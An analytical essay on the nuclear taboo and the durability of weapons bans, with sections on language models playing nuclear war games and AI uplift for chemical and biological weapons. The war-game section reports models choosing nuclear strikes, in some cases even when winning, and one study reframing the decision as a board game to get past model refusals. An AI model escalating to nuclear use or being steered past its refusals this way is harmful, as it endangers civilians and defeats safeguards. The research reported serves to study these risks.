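Unlike survey respondents, American presidents have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons during actual wars, and their officials kept notes. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* examines four wars in which American leaders considered using them: the war with Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. They used them only against Japan. None of the later enemies had nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam.

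### From Hiroshima to the Gulf War

In 1945 hardly anyone in the American government treated the atomic bomb as forbidden. Officials argued over targets, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, struck Kyoto off the list, but few asked whether to use the bomb at all. An American fire raid had already killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, so the new weapon did not obviously break a moral limit. Attitudes began to shift within days of the Hiroshima bombing. On 10 August President Truman ordered that nobody use a third bomb without his express approval. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

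Truman told reporters in November 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, that the bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. One American official warned that even if an atomic attack achieved no more than conventional bombing, "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different".

President Eisenhower resented this distinction. In March 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that somehow they would have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. That May the National Security Council accepted plans that included atomic strikes if the truce talks failed, but the talks produced an armistice in July.

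Tannenwald thinks that worry about public reactions at home and abroad kept Eisenhower from using nuclear weapons in Korea. The notes from May 1953 support deterrence as an explanation at least as well, because his main fear was that Soviet aircraft would attack Japan's almost undefended cities. Korea also offered few good targets for a small stockpile. The norm made it harder to use the bomb, but nobody can tell whether it decided the outcome.

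By the time of the Vietnam War, the United States had thousands of small nuclear warheads for battlefield use. Four scientists who studied their possible use in Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1966 found few worthwhile targets among scattered guerrillas. They also warned that American ports and bases would make much better targets if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland had his staff prepare for possible nuclear use near Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, and President Johnson ordered the planning to stop. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until that February, later wrote that he had privately urged Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1972 President Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger replied that it would be too much.

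During the Gulf War, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell to look into nuclear options. Powell's staff calculated that seriously damaging one armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small warheads, and Powell concluded that using them was impractical. President Bush had privately decided not to answer an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear weapons, but his secretary of state kept his warnings to Iraq vague so that Saddam Hussein would fear a nuclear reply.

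Using nuclear weapons became less respectable from one war to the next. But the Soviet arsenal grew and American conventional weapons improved over the same decades, so four cases can't separate the effect of the norm from the effects of deterrence and the weapons' low military usefulness. Tannenwald argues persuasively that the norm came from pressure by protest movements, the United Nations and states without the bomb. The American government resisted it for years because it threatened the country's freedom to rely on nuclear weapons, and a tentative taboo had begun to form before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s. This history makes it hard to dismiss the norm as a disguise for American interests, but it doesn't show that the norm prevented the use of nuclear weapons in any particular war.

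### Warheads designed to be more usable

In 1958 Lieutenant General James Gavin, who had promoted small nuclear weapons in the US Army, predicted that they would become conventional because of their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling. Dulles thought much the same. The weapons did not become conventional, which suggests that improving a weapon is not enough to wear down restraint.

#### The neutron bomb

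In the 1970s NATO expected Soviet tanks to outnumber its own in a war over West Germany. Its nuclear weapons could stop them, but using them would wreck the country NATO was defending. American designers offered a warhead that would kill tank crews mainly with radiation and cause less blast. The *Washington Post* revealed in June 1977 that the budget included money for it, and the press called it the neutron bomb.

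Supporters of the neutron bomb said it would spare towns and the civilians living in them. Opponents objected that it killed people and left buildings standing. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a perversion of thinking, and Soviet propaganda called it the perfect capitalist weapon. President Carter wanted European governments to commit to deploying the warhead before he built it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would accept deployment only if another country on the continent did too. In April 1978 Carter postponed production against the advice of his senior officials. According to Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, Carter did not want the world to think of him as an ogre. President Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the warheads in the United States, which scrapped them after the Cold War.

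Condemnation clearly mattered in the neutron bomb dispute, but a general nuclear taboo can't explain it. NATO already had about 7,000 American warheads in Europe, most of them more destructive, and they caused less outrage. People objected to a weapon that seemed designed to spare property rather than lives. Alliance politics also played a part, since each government wanted another to take the blame. The dispute was also about building and deploying a weapon in peacetime, which is easier to refuse than using one to avoid defeat.

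#### Low-yield warheads

In 1993 Congress barred research that could lead to new warheads with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The sponsors feared that small warheads would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. Congress repealed the ban in 2003. In 2018 the Trump administration announced a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and the navy had it at sea by the end of 2019.

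The threat, as well as the technology, had changed. American planners worried that Russia might use one small weapon and assume the United States would not answer with a huge one. Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, argued for being able to respond in kind. This argument met much less public resistance than the neutron bomb had, probably because it rested on deterrence and because no ally had to accept the warhead on its soil.

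Since 2022 Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine, which has none. Russia has a large stock of small warheads but has not used any. Fear of the Western response, the limited value of a strike against dispersed troops, and the likely reaction of China and India would all explain this restraint, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the norm either.

#### Does accuracy save civilians?

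An accurate warhead can destroy a hardened target with a smaller explosion. The analysts Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in 2009 that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the existing long-range missiles, and perhaps as few as 700 with accurate low-yield weapons. The lower figure assumes remote targets and explosions in the air, which cause less fallout. China then had about 20 silos for long-range missiles. Analysts have since identified some 300 new ones, so the same attack would now take many more warheads. Even the most accurate weapon would kill people around a target inside a city, and the calculation leaves out Chinese retaliation.

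In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin examine how such weapons would affect restraint. They show that the "rational" explanations of restraint lead to forecasts that contradict one another, and so do the "moral" explanations.

| What holds leaders back | Expected effect of accurate low-yield warheads |
|---|---|
| Cost: retaliation would do unbearable damage | Leaders expect less damage, so use may become more likely |
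| Credibility: enemies believe nuclear threats | Threats become more believable, so use may become less likely |
| Taboo: any nuclear use is abhorrent | No change |
| Protection of civilians: the weapons kill too many | The objection weakens, so use may become more likely |
| Contestation: people argue over which norm applies | Depends on who wins the argument |

In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that this was a moral reason to build more precise nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin think campaigners who now call nuclear weapons indiscriminate risk the same reply. If people come to judge weapons by their precision, they may stop caring whether a weapon is nuclear.

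Precision seems to create a real danger that nuclear weapons will be used, and some military leaders already see that possibility. General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, asked whether precision makes the weapons more usable and answered, "It could be." But supporters of the neutron bomb made the same argument, and it failed in Europe. Russians in one survey also rejected a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area, which suggests that the objection to nuclear use doesn't depend only on the number of deaths.

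### Games with officials and experts

War games let organisers record how players argue in many invented crises, whereas archives cover what leaders did in a few real ones. John Emery, in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), studied games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, ran in the 1950s. Many of the players had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few took nuclear war lightly. Nuclear use was more likely in later games that relied heavily on computers. Emery suspects that the computers counted only material costs, whereas playing a role in person made people feel the weight of their decisions.

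Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of 26 war games played by American officials and experts between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. Some feared retaliation, some thought conventional weapons would work better, and others worried about their country's reputation, including being seen as a warmonger. All these reasons fit the simple decision rule. The players debated nuclear strikes rather than treating them as unthinkable, though the organisers had forced the subject on them.

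Later games have concentrated on what leads players to use nuclear weapons. *Confronting Armageddon*, a report by CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024), describes a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that teams of experts played 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and defeat threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. The threat of defeat contributed more to this pressure than any feature of the weapons. However, Goddard and Larkin cite a 2023 gaming experiment as a sign that low-yield options might affect decisions, and they want organisers to test rival moral arguments in the same way.

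### Language models as players

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight nations run by models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models for a single move in a game that a nuclear launch always won. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation in a crisis.

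| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | Three starting scenarios, 27 possible actions | Rare |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | In 95 per cent of games |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | 0 to 100 per cent of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Under 2 per cent of escalation answers, for every model |

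Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises because one study counted answers and the other counted whole games. A game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, two on each turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the set-up and from players reacting to each other.

In Payne's games both sides moved at the same time. Each model announced what it intended to do, then chose an action from a list running from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and when one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models rarely went as far as full-scale nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of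 its games but never chose full-scale war, and Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents escalated a lesser choice. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, so some of the smaller nuclear strikes may not have been deliberate either.

#### What moved the answers

Deadlines had the largest effect in Payne's study. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of the scenarios. Touchent's study isolates its variable better, because it fixed the history of the game and changed only the share of resources. The enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model launched.

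| Model and language of the prompt | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, English | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, English | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90 | 17 | 0 |

Claude Opus launched only to avoid defeat, much as the Taiwan players felt the most pressure when they were losing. GPT-5.2 launched even when it was about to win anyway. The language of reasoning also affected some models. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet, in an English prompt, to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of the easy-win runs. When the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt had left out. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki shaped the model's associations,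 but couldn't inspect the training data to check. Language made little difference to five of the nine models, most of which launched almost every time.

Jensen and colleagues put real countries in the same scenarios. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real doctrines, since the models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

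Chance also affected the models' answers. The team asked every question five times, and the five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

#### Weak evidence about governments

Unlike a government, a model can lose its restraint when it takes notes in another language, which is reason enough not to treat its choices as a forecast of what a cabinet would do. Models also have no cities to lose and no voters to face. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that steadied Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

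The games also reward aggression. Touchent's prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it left out civilians. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a board game. Refusal is the closest these systems come to treating an option as unthinkable, and the experiment had to avoid it to get any data. Multiple-choice questions also distort answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 40 of 136 answers, usually to attach conditions or combine the listed options.

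Payne raises the opposite possibility, that the taboo is as fragile as the models' choices suggest and humans have never faced enough pressure to break it. The restraint of Pauly's players is evidence against this, since they also knew nobody would die. But no study has put officials and models through the same nuclear scenario. The nearest comparison is a 2024 game about a US-China conflict, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

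#### Why advice still matters

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements still allow models to help write the assessments and lists of options those humans receive. Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials may come to rely on such advice and approve it with little thought.

A taboo works largely by keeping people from considering an option. Jensen and colleagues found that models almost never recommended nuclear use but chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model. A model used as an adviser that proposes nuclear threats this often could make them routine without ever recommending a strike. An official who asks a model only once also can't tell whether it would answer differently a second time.

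## Comparisons across many weapons bans

Historians know most about restraint in the use of poison gas and nuclear weapons, but two cases are too few to show what usually happens to a ban. Governments have tried to restrict dozens of other weapons, from crossbows to missiles in space, and a few scholars have compared these attempts to find out which restrictions last.

### Forty-four attempts

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts at arms control, beginning with ancient Indian codes that forbade poisoned arrows. For each attempt, it records the motive, the kind of restriction and whether the restriction restrained states. A ban with a few violators can still count as a success. The table sorts the verdicts into six groups.

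| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Poisoned bullets (1675), expanding bullets (1899), blinding lasers (1995) |
| Generally successful | 9 | Chemical weapons (1993), anti-personnel mines (1997) |
| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons (1980) |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Bombs from balloons (1899), intermediate-range missiles (1987) |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows (1139), gas shells (1899), submarine attacks on merchant ships (1936) |
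| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 25 were at least generally successful. Eight of the ten that aimed only to spare soldiers needless suffering reached that level, compared with two of the eight that aimed only to protect civilians, the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. A likely reason is that an army can usually replace a weapon that causes cruel wounds with one that disables soldiers just as well. Weapons that endanger civilians often do so because they have a long range or cover a wide area, which is also why armies want them.

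These verdicts are judgement calls, and some are now out of date. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in October 2022, before any state had left the treaties on mines or cluster munitions. They also attribute the fate of the neutron bomb to tacit cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, although quarrels within NATO did more to keep it out of Europe.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a restriction's success depends on whether states want it and whether it can work. Whether states want it depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value. To work, it needs a clear line, rules that armies are able to follow, some way to see whether others are complying, and preferably few states whose consent matters. They think military value is the most important factor, but not the only one. Most states gave up gas, for example, even though forcing an enemy to fight in masks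 and protective suits has some military value.

They argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in battle more than law does. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it, though no treaty covered the weapon. All three unwritten arrangements on their list succeeded, which they take as a sign that legal form hardly matters. But failed unwritten arrangements leave little evidence, so the list probably omits many of them.

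The list also has no scores for a weapon's military value or the clarity of the rule, so the claim that these features make bans succeed rests on Scharre and Lamberth's reading of the cases, not on a statistical test.

### Weapons that resist regulation

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, starts from the weapon instead of the agreement. Watts thinks the historical record is more mixed than Captain Mahan, the American delegate at The Hague, suggested in the remark that opens the article. Mahan said that people have always called new weapons barbarous and armies have adopted them anyway.

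In Watts's account, a weapon tends to be hard to regulate if it gives an army unusual access to enemy targets, if armies have already built it into their operations, or if field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. Public disgust at a weapon makes it easier to regulate. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that could upset their dominance, but they rarely succeed. A weapon's novelty has no consistent effect on how easily it can be regulated.

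Most of these traits can change after governments sign a treaty. Engineers can make a weapon more effective, armies can come to depend on it, and surgeons can learn to treat its wounds. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth summarise alongside Watts's, argues that an existing treaty makes further restrictions easier unless technology has since made the weapon more useful.

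### Bans that come before the weapon

Some governments have tried to ban a weapon before it reached the battlefield. They had no victims to point to, and they had to guess how the technology would develop.

In 1868, nineteen states signed a declaration in St Petersburg against small projectiles that explode or burn. Inventors had designed explosive bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, but newer versions also exploded inside people. New technology soon made the wording outdated. Finabel (2026), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, notes that explosive rounds for heavy machine guns and aircraft cannon are now commonplace.

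The declaration still influenced how states treated expanding bullets. In the 1890s Britain began making bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded in the body without exploding. British ministers said the declaration didn't cover them, but critics replied that they broke its spirit. The Hague conference banned expanding bullets in 1899, partly because other powers were happy to deprive Britain of an advantage, and Britain accepted the ban by 1907. Armies mostly don't use such bullets today, though police forces and hunters still do.

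The ban on blinding lasers has also lasted. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross compared them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two types of laser that could be used to blind people. The US Defense Department dropped its own programme and its opposition to a ban, and governments adopted a protocol on 13 October 1995. By July 2024, 110 states had joined, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*.

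Since then lasers have improved, but no new threat has made armies need to blind people permanently. The protocol lets them use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy, and it doesn't cover accidental blinding by lasers used for other purposes. This narrow scope probably explains much of its success, as Scharre and Lamberth argue. It also means the ban has never had to restrain an army that badly wanted the weapon.

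### The bombing of cities

The Hague delegates also banned dropping explosives from balloons in 1899, but only for five years, because they expected more accurate aircraft soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed a general renewal. Britain, which had refused to ratify the original ban, now wanted to extend it because aircraft might threaten British naval supremacy. Governments instead agreed not to bombard "undefended" towns by any means.

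During the First World War, Germany carried out 78 airship and aeroplane raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people. The bombs did little military damage but caused panic, and air force leaders, especially in Britain, concluded that larger raids could break an enemy's will. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules against bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted them.

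When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could hardly retaliate, but Britain could, and Hitler at first forbade terror raids on it unless he ordered them personally. Britain avoided targets on German soil until May 1940, when German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam. Britain then attacked oil and rail targets in German cities, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit much else too. On 24 August, lost German crews bombed central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Germany launched the Blitz. By the end of the war, the Royal Air Force estimated that more than 20 German cities were at least 40 per cent destroyed.

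Aircraft could reach a city long before they could reliably hit a factory inside it. An air force that obeyed the rules would have had to give up most long-range bombing in the middle of a war for survival. Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on accident and on the complexity of the rules. They draw on Thomas Schelling's observation that enemies who can't negotiate can still settle on a simple limit such as "no gas", but a rule that permits bombing near civilians in some circumstances doesn't provide such a limit.

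Germany's accidental bombing of London in August 1940 probably mattered less than some accounts suggest. Britain had built its air force around long-range bombing and had already been hitting German cities for three months. The belief that bombing would break civilian morale was wrong, since morale didn't collapse on either side. But expecting bombing to be useful was enough to end the restraint, as it was with gas at Ypres.

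### Submarines and merchant ships

Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, and the other delegates voted it down. Many thought submarines would only defend coasts. Submarines therefore came under the old rules for surface warships, which had to warn a merchant ship before attacking, search it, and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and it has no room for another ship's crew.

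German submarines mostly followed these rules at the start of the First World War. Britain made that harder by arming its merchant ships. It told foreign governments that the guns were purely defensive, but told its captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany, under British blockade, declared the waters around Britain a war zone. That May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. American protests led Germany to limit its submarine attacks for long periods, until it announced unrestricted attacks in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April.

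Between the wars, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France objected, and governments reaffirmed the old rules on submarine warfare in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his navy to obey them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but the order lasted only weeks. Radio had made even unarmed merchant ships dangerous, because they could report a submarine's position to warships. In December 1941 the United States, which had protested loudly in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

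Technology made sinking merchant ships without warning, which was forbidden, almost the only effective way to use a submarine. Surfacing to warn a ship first, as the law required, became close to suicidal once merchant ships carried guns and radios. The threat also grew because both world wars became contests to starve the enemy of supplies. Legro's point that German submariners saw sinking merchant ships as their job may explain why Germany abandoned the rules so quickly, but it can't explain why the American navy did the same.

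The norm partly survived. The judges at Nuremberg still treated the 1936 rules as law and found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but they didn't base his sentence on this because the Allies had fought in much the same way.

### Whether norms die

Scholars disagree about whether to call this the death of a norm. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear*, concluded that the norms against unrestricted submarine warfare and mercenaries were dead or dying. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six cases to explain when norms die. The challengers have to be stronger than the defenders. If they are, a precise norm dies when the surrounding conditions are changing, because nobody can stretch its wording to fit, while a vague norm in stable conditions survives in a narrower form.

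Events since then fit this theory fairly well. The mine ban is precise, and Ukraine failed to establish that it allows suspension in wartime. The treaty has lost members but not collapsed, which the theory can explain because the treaty's defenders still far outnumber the states that left. But counting states may be the wrong way to measure strength, because several of the most powerful never joined.

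Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject most claims that a norm has died. They define death as ceasing "to exist in any form", and find that none of the four norms they examine, including the one on submarines, meets that definition. They argue that norms instead become obsolete, change, or give way to other norms. In their view, frequent violations are a poor sign that a norm is weak, because each norm belongs to a larger structure of rules that can revive it. The history of bombing supports this view. The rules on bombing failed in the 1940s, but in 1977 governments adopted a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that restricted air attacks on civilians in much more detail.

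But their definition is so strict that almost no norm could fail it, and it is a poor guide to how well a norm protects people. The rule on merchant ships may have survived in 1942 as a principle, but it didn't save many sailors. For someone asking whether a ban will hold when a weapon improves, a norm that returns thirty years later has failed in the meantime. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) note in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* that researchers measure a norm's strength in very different ways and often reach competing conclusions as a result.

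Redefining a norm may also harm it more than breaking it. Ryder McKeown makes this argument about the Bush administration and torture. In *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter doubts that McKeown proved it.

### The selection problem

Counts of successful bans are a flawed measure of how well bans work, because states tend to ban weapons they can do without. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this point about chemical and biological weapons, whose limited strategic value made restraint easier. States will comply with a ban on a useless weapon even if they don't care about the rule.

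A made-up example with ten bans shows how misleading this can be. It uses the earlier decision rule, in which an army breaks a ban when the weapon's military utility (U) exceeds expected retaliation plus normative cost (R + N).

| Ban | R + N | Highest U so far | Record | Result if U rose to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | Kept | Kept |
| B | 50 | 5 | Kept | Kept |
| C | 30 | 10 | Kept | Broken |
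| D | 15 | 5 | Kept | Broken |
| E | 15 | 0 | Kept | Broken |
| F | 10 | 5 | Kept | Broken |
| G | 5 | 0 | Kept | Broken |
| H | 50 | 40 | Kept | Kept |
| I | 30 | 40 | Broken | Broken |
| J | 10 | 40 | Broken | Broken |

Eight of the ten bans have held, but this is weaker evidence that bans work than it looks, because armies have seriously wanted only three of the weapons, and only one of those three bans held. At that rate, about three of the ten bans would survive if every weapon became as useful as those three. Ban A is ten times stronger than ban G, but their records look the same.

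Better data can fix only part of this. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every agreement proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect, so it covers some weapons that states refused to give up, but not weapons that nobody proposed to restrict.

The bias also has limits. Campaigners targeted mines and cluster munitions because armies were using them heavily. If Price is right that stigma kept armies from improving gas, a ban can be part of the reason a weapon has low utility, and excluding every ban on a weak weapon would leave out some bans that worked.

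### What the comparisons still support

The most informative cases are those in which a weapon became valuable to a government that had accepted limits on it. Restraint gave way in the cases of gas in 1915, submarines in both world wars and city bombing in 1940. The mine ban on NATO's eastern edge is a milder example. The main exception is gas in the Second World War, though historians disagree about how much armies stood to gain from it. There are too few cases to estimate reliably how often bans fail under pressure, but they are clearly in danger when the banned weapon is highly useful.

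The evidence for simple rules is weaker than Scharre and Lamberth suggest. They speculate that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked better than limits on their use. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, and the United States proposed abolishing bombers in 1932, but other governments refused because they wanted to keep these weapons. Complete bans may look more durable partly because states agree to them only for weapons they can spare.

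The best evidence that simple rules hold up better comes from Legro's comparison of Britain and Germany, which both kept the simple rule on gas and broke the complicated ones on bombing and submarines. But neither country expected gas to be as useful as bombers and submarines might be.

The submarine case provides firmer evidence on a narrower point, because the orders and their dates show how the restraint failed. Navies ordered their crews to obey the rules, found that doing so put the crews in great danger, and withdrew the orders. A rule that lets militaries keep a weapon but takes away its main advantage is unlikely to last through a major war, however many governments sign it.

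## AI in the design of chemical and biological weapons

The bans on chemical and biological weapons have lasted partly because governments expected to gain little from breaking them. AI might weaken the bans by helping scientists design a more useful weapon, or by helping people without scientific training make an old one. A state with a chemical industry already knows how to make poison gas, so AI matters to it mainly if a new design has advantages over existing ones. Small groups may lack that knowledge, and a taboo among governments hardly affects them.

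### What assessors have concluded

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who developed software for finding medicines, reported that such a program had proposed thousands of molecules within a few hours that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. They made none of the molecules and published the result as a warning.

Assessors have since concentrated on uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other tools would give them. In 2025 the OPCW asked 15 specialists from 14 countries to study AI and chemistry. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concluded that AI tools were already speeding up chemical research and could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals or modify existing ones. The specialists were judging what is possible and did not try to measure the effect.

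The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that chatbots let novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches do. Some experts conclude from this that AI makes it somewhat easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the real-world risk, because producing such weapons involves practical barriers that information doesn't remove.

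The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has some of the few direct measurements of their abilities. By December 2025 the best models had far surpassed people with doctorates on its private test of biological knowledge and were catching up fast in chemistry, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute added that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" for a model to match the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult piece of laboratory biology with AI as with only the internet.

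These figures come from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The most recent published judgements come from the developers. When OpenAI released an agent in 2025 that could browse the web and run code, it applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Other developers acted similarly that year because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

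Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, judges its models against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as past the lower threshold but not the higher one, and called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it said it had reached the same conclusion, again with some uncertainty.

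Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company revised its definition of the higher threshold between the two releases, so the verdicts before and after may not be strictly comparable. According to a news summary on Webull, a share-trading platform, the August report rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. A capable model can still pose a low risk, because the risk also depends on who can get past the safeguards and what they could do afterwards.

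An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the September verdict rested mostly on tests in which people worked with the model. The reviewers urged Anthropic to run more of these tests and commission independent assessments. That seems sensible when the company that profits from a model also decides whether it is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

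### What a new design could offer a state

Lack of knowledge has seldom kept a state with a chemical industry from using gas. German industry could supply it in 1915 with little strain, and armies in Syria and Ukraine used chlorine and tear gas, both more than a century old. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence view that several states probably still have offensive chemical and biological programmes. Those governments employ their own experts, so a chatbot that explains known weapons adds little to what they already know.

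A deadlier gas might not make modern militaries much more likely to use chemical weapons. Germany did not use its nerve agents in the Second World War, and if Devereaux is right that gas does little against modern armies, a deadlier gas has much the same limitation.

A new design might instead help a government avoid the treaty's lists, get past detectors or escape blame. The Novichok nerve agents offer some evidence on all three. Soviet scientists developed them in secret, and none was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when someone used one against Sergei Skripal in 2018. British scientists identified it within about a week, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the finding the next month, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. In 2019 the convention's members added these agents to the lists. Using an unlisted agent gained the attacker very little, but Britain has unusually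 good laboratories, and a poorer country might have taken much longer to identify the agent.

Novelty can even make blame more likely. Almost any army can get chlorine, but few countries could have produced a Novichok agent, which narrowed the search for a culprit. The decision rule shows what this could mean. In the original example, an army had an 80 per cent chance of being blamed, expected retaliation and normative cost added up to 52, and the weapon's military utility was 40. Suppose that a rare agent raises the chance of blame to 95 per cent:

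- Expected retaliation rises from 32 to 38.
- Expected condemnation abroad rises from 16 to 19.
- Disquiet in the army's own ranks stays at 4.

The total is now 61, so the army has more reason to hold back. But this protection lasts only while few countries can design such agents. If AI spreads that ability, a new agent will no longer suggest which country made it, and the chance of blame could fall below the original 80 per cent. A fall to 50 per cent was enough to make use the better choice in the original example.

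AI might change biological weapons more than chemical ones. Commanders have distrusted biological weapons partly because disease can spread back to the attacker's own soldiers and citizens. Officials who believed that AI had given them a controllable weapon would lose that reason for restraint, even if they were wrong. Falkenhayn similarly misjudged what gas would achieve when Germany used it at Ypres.

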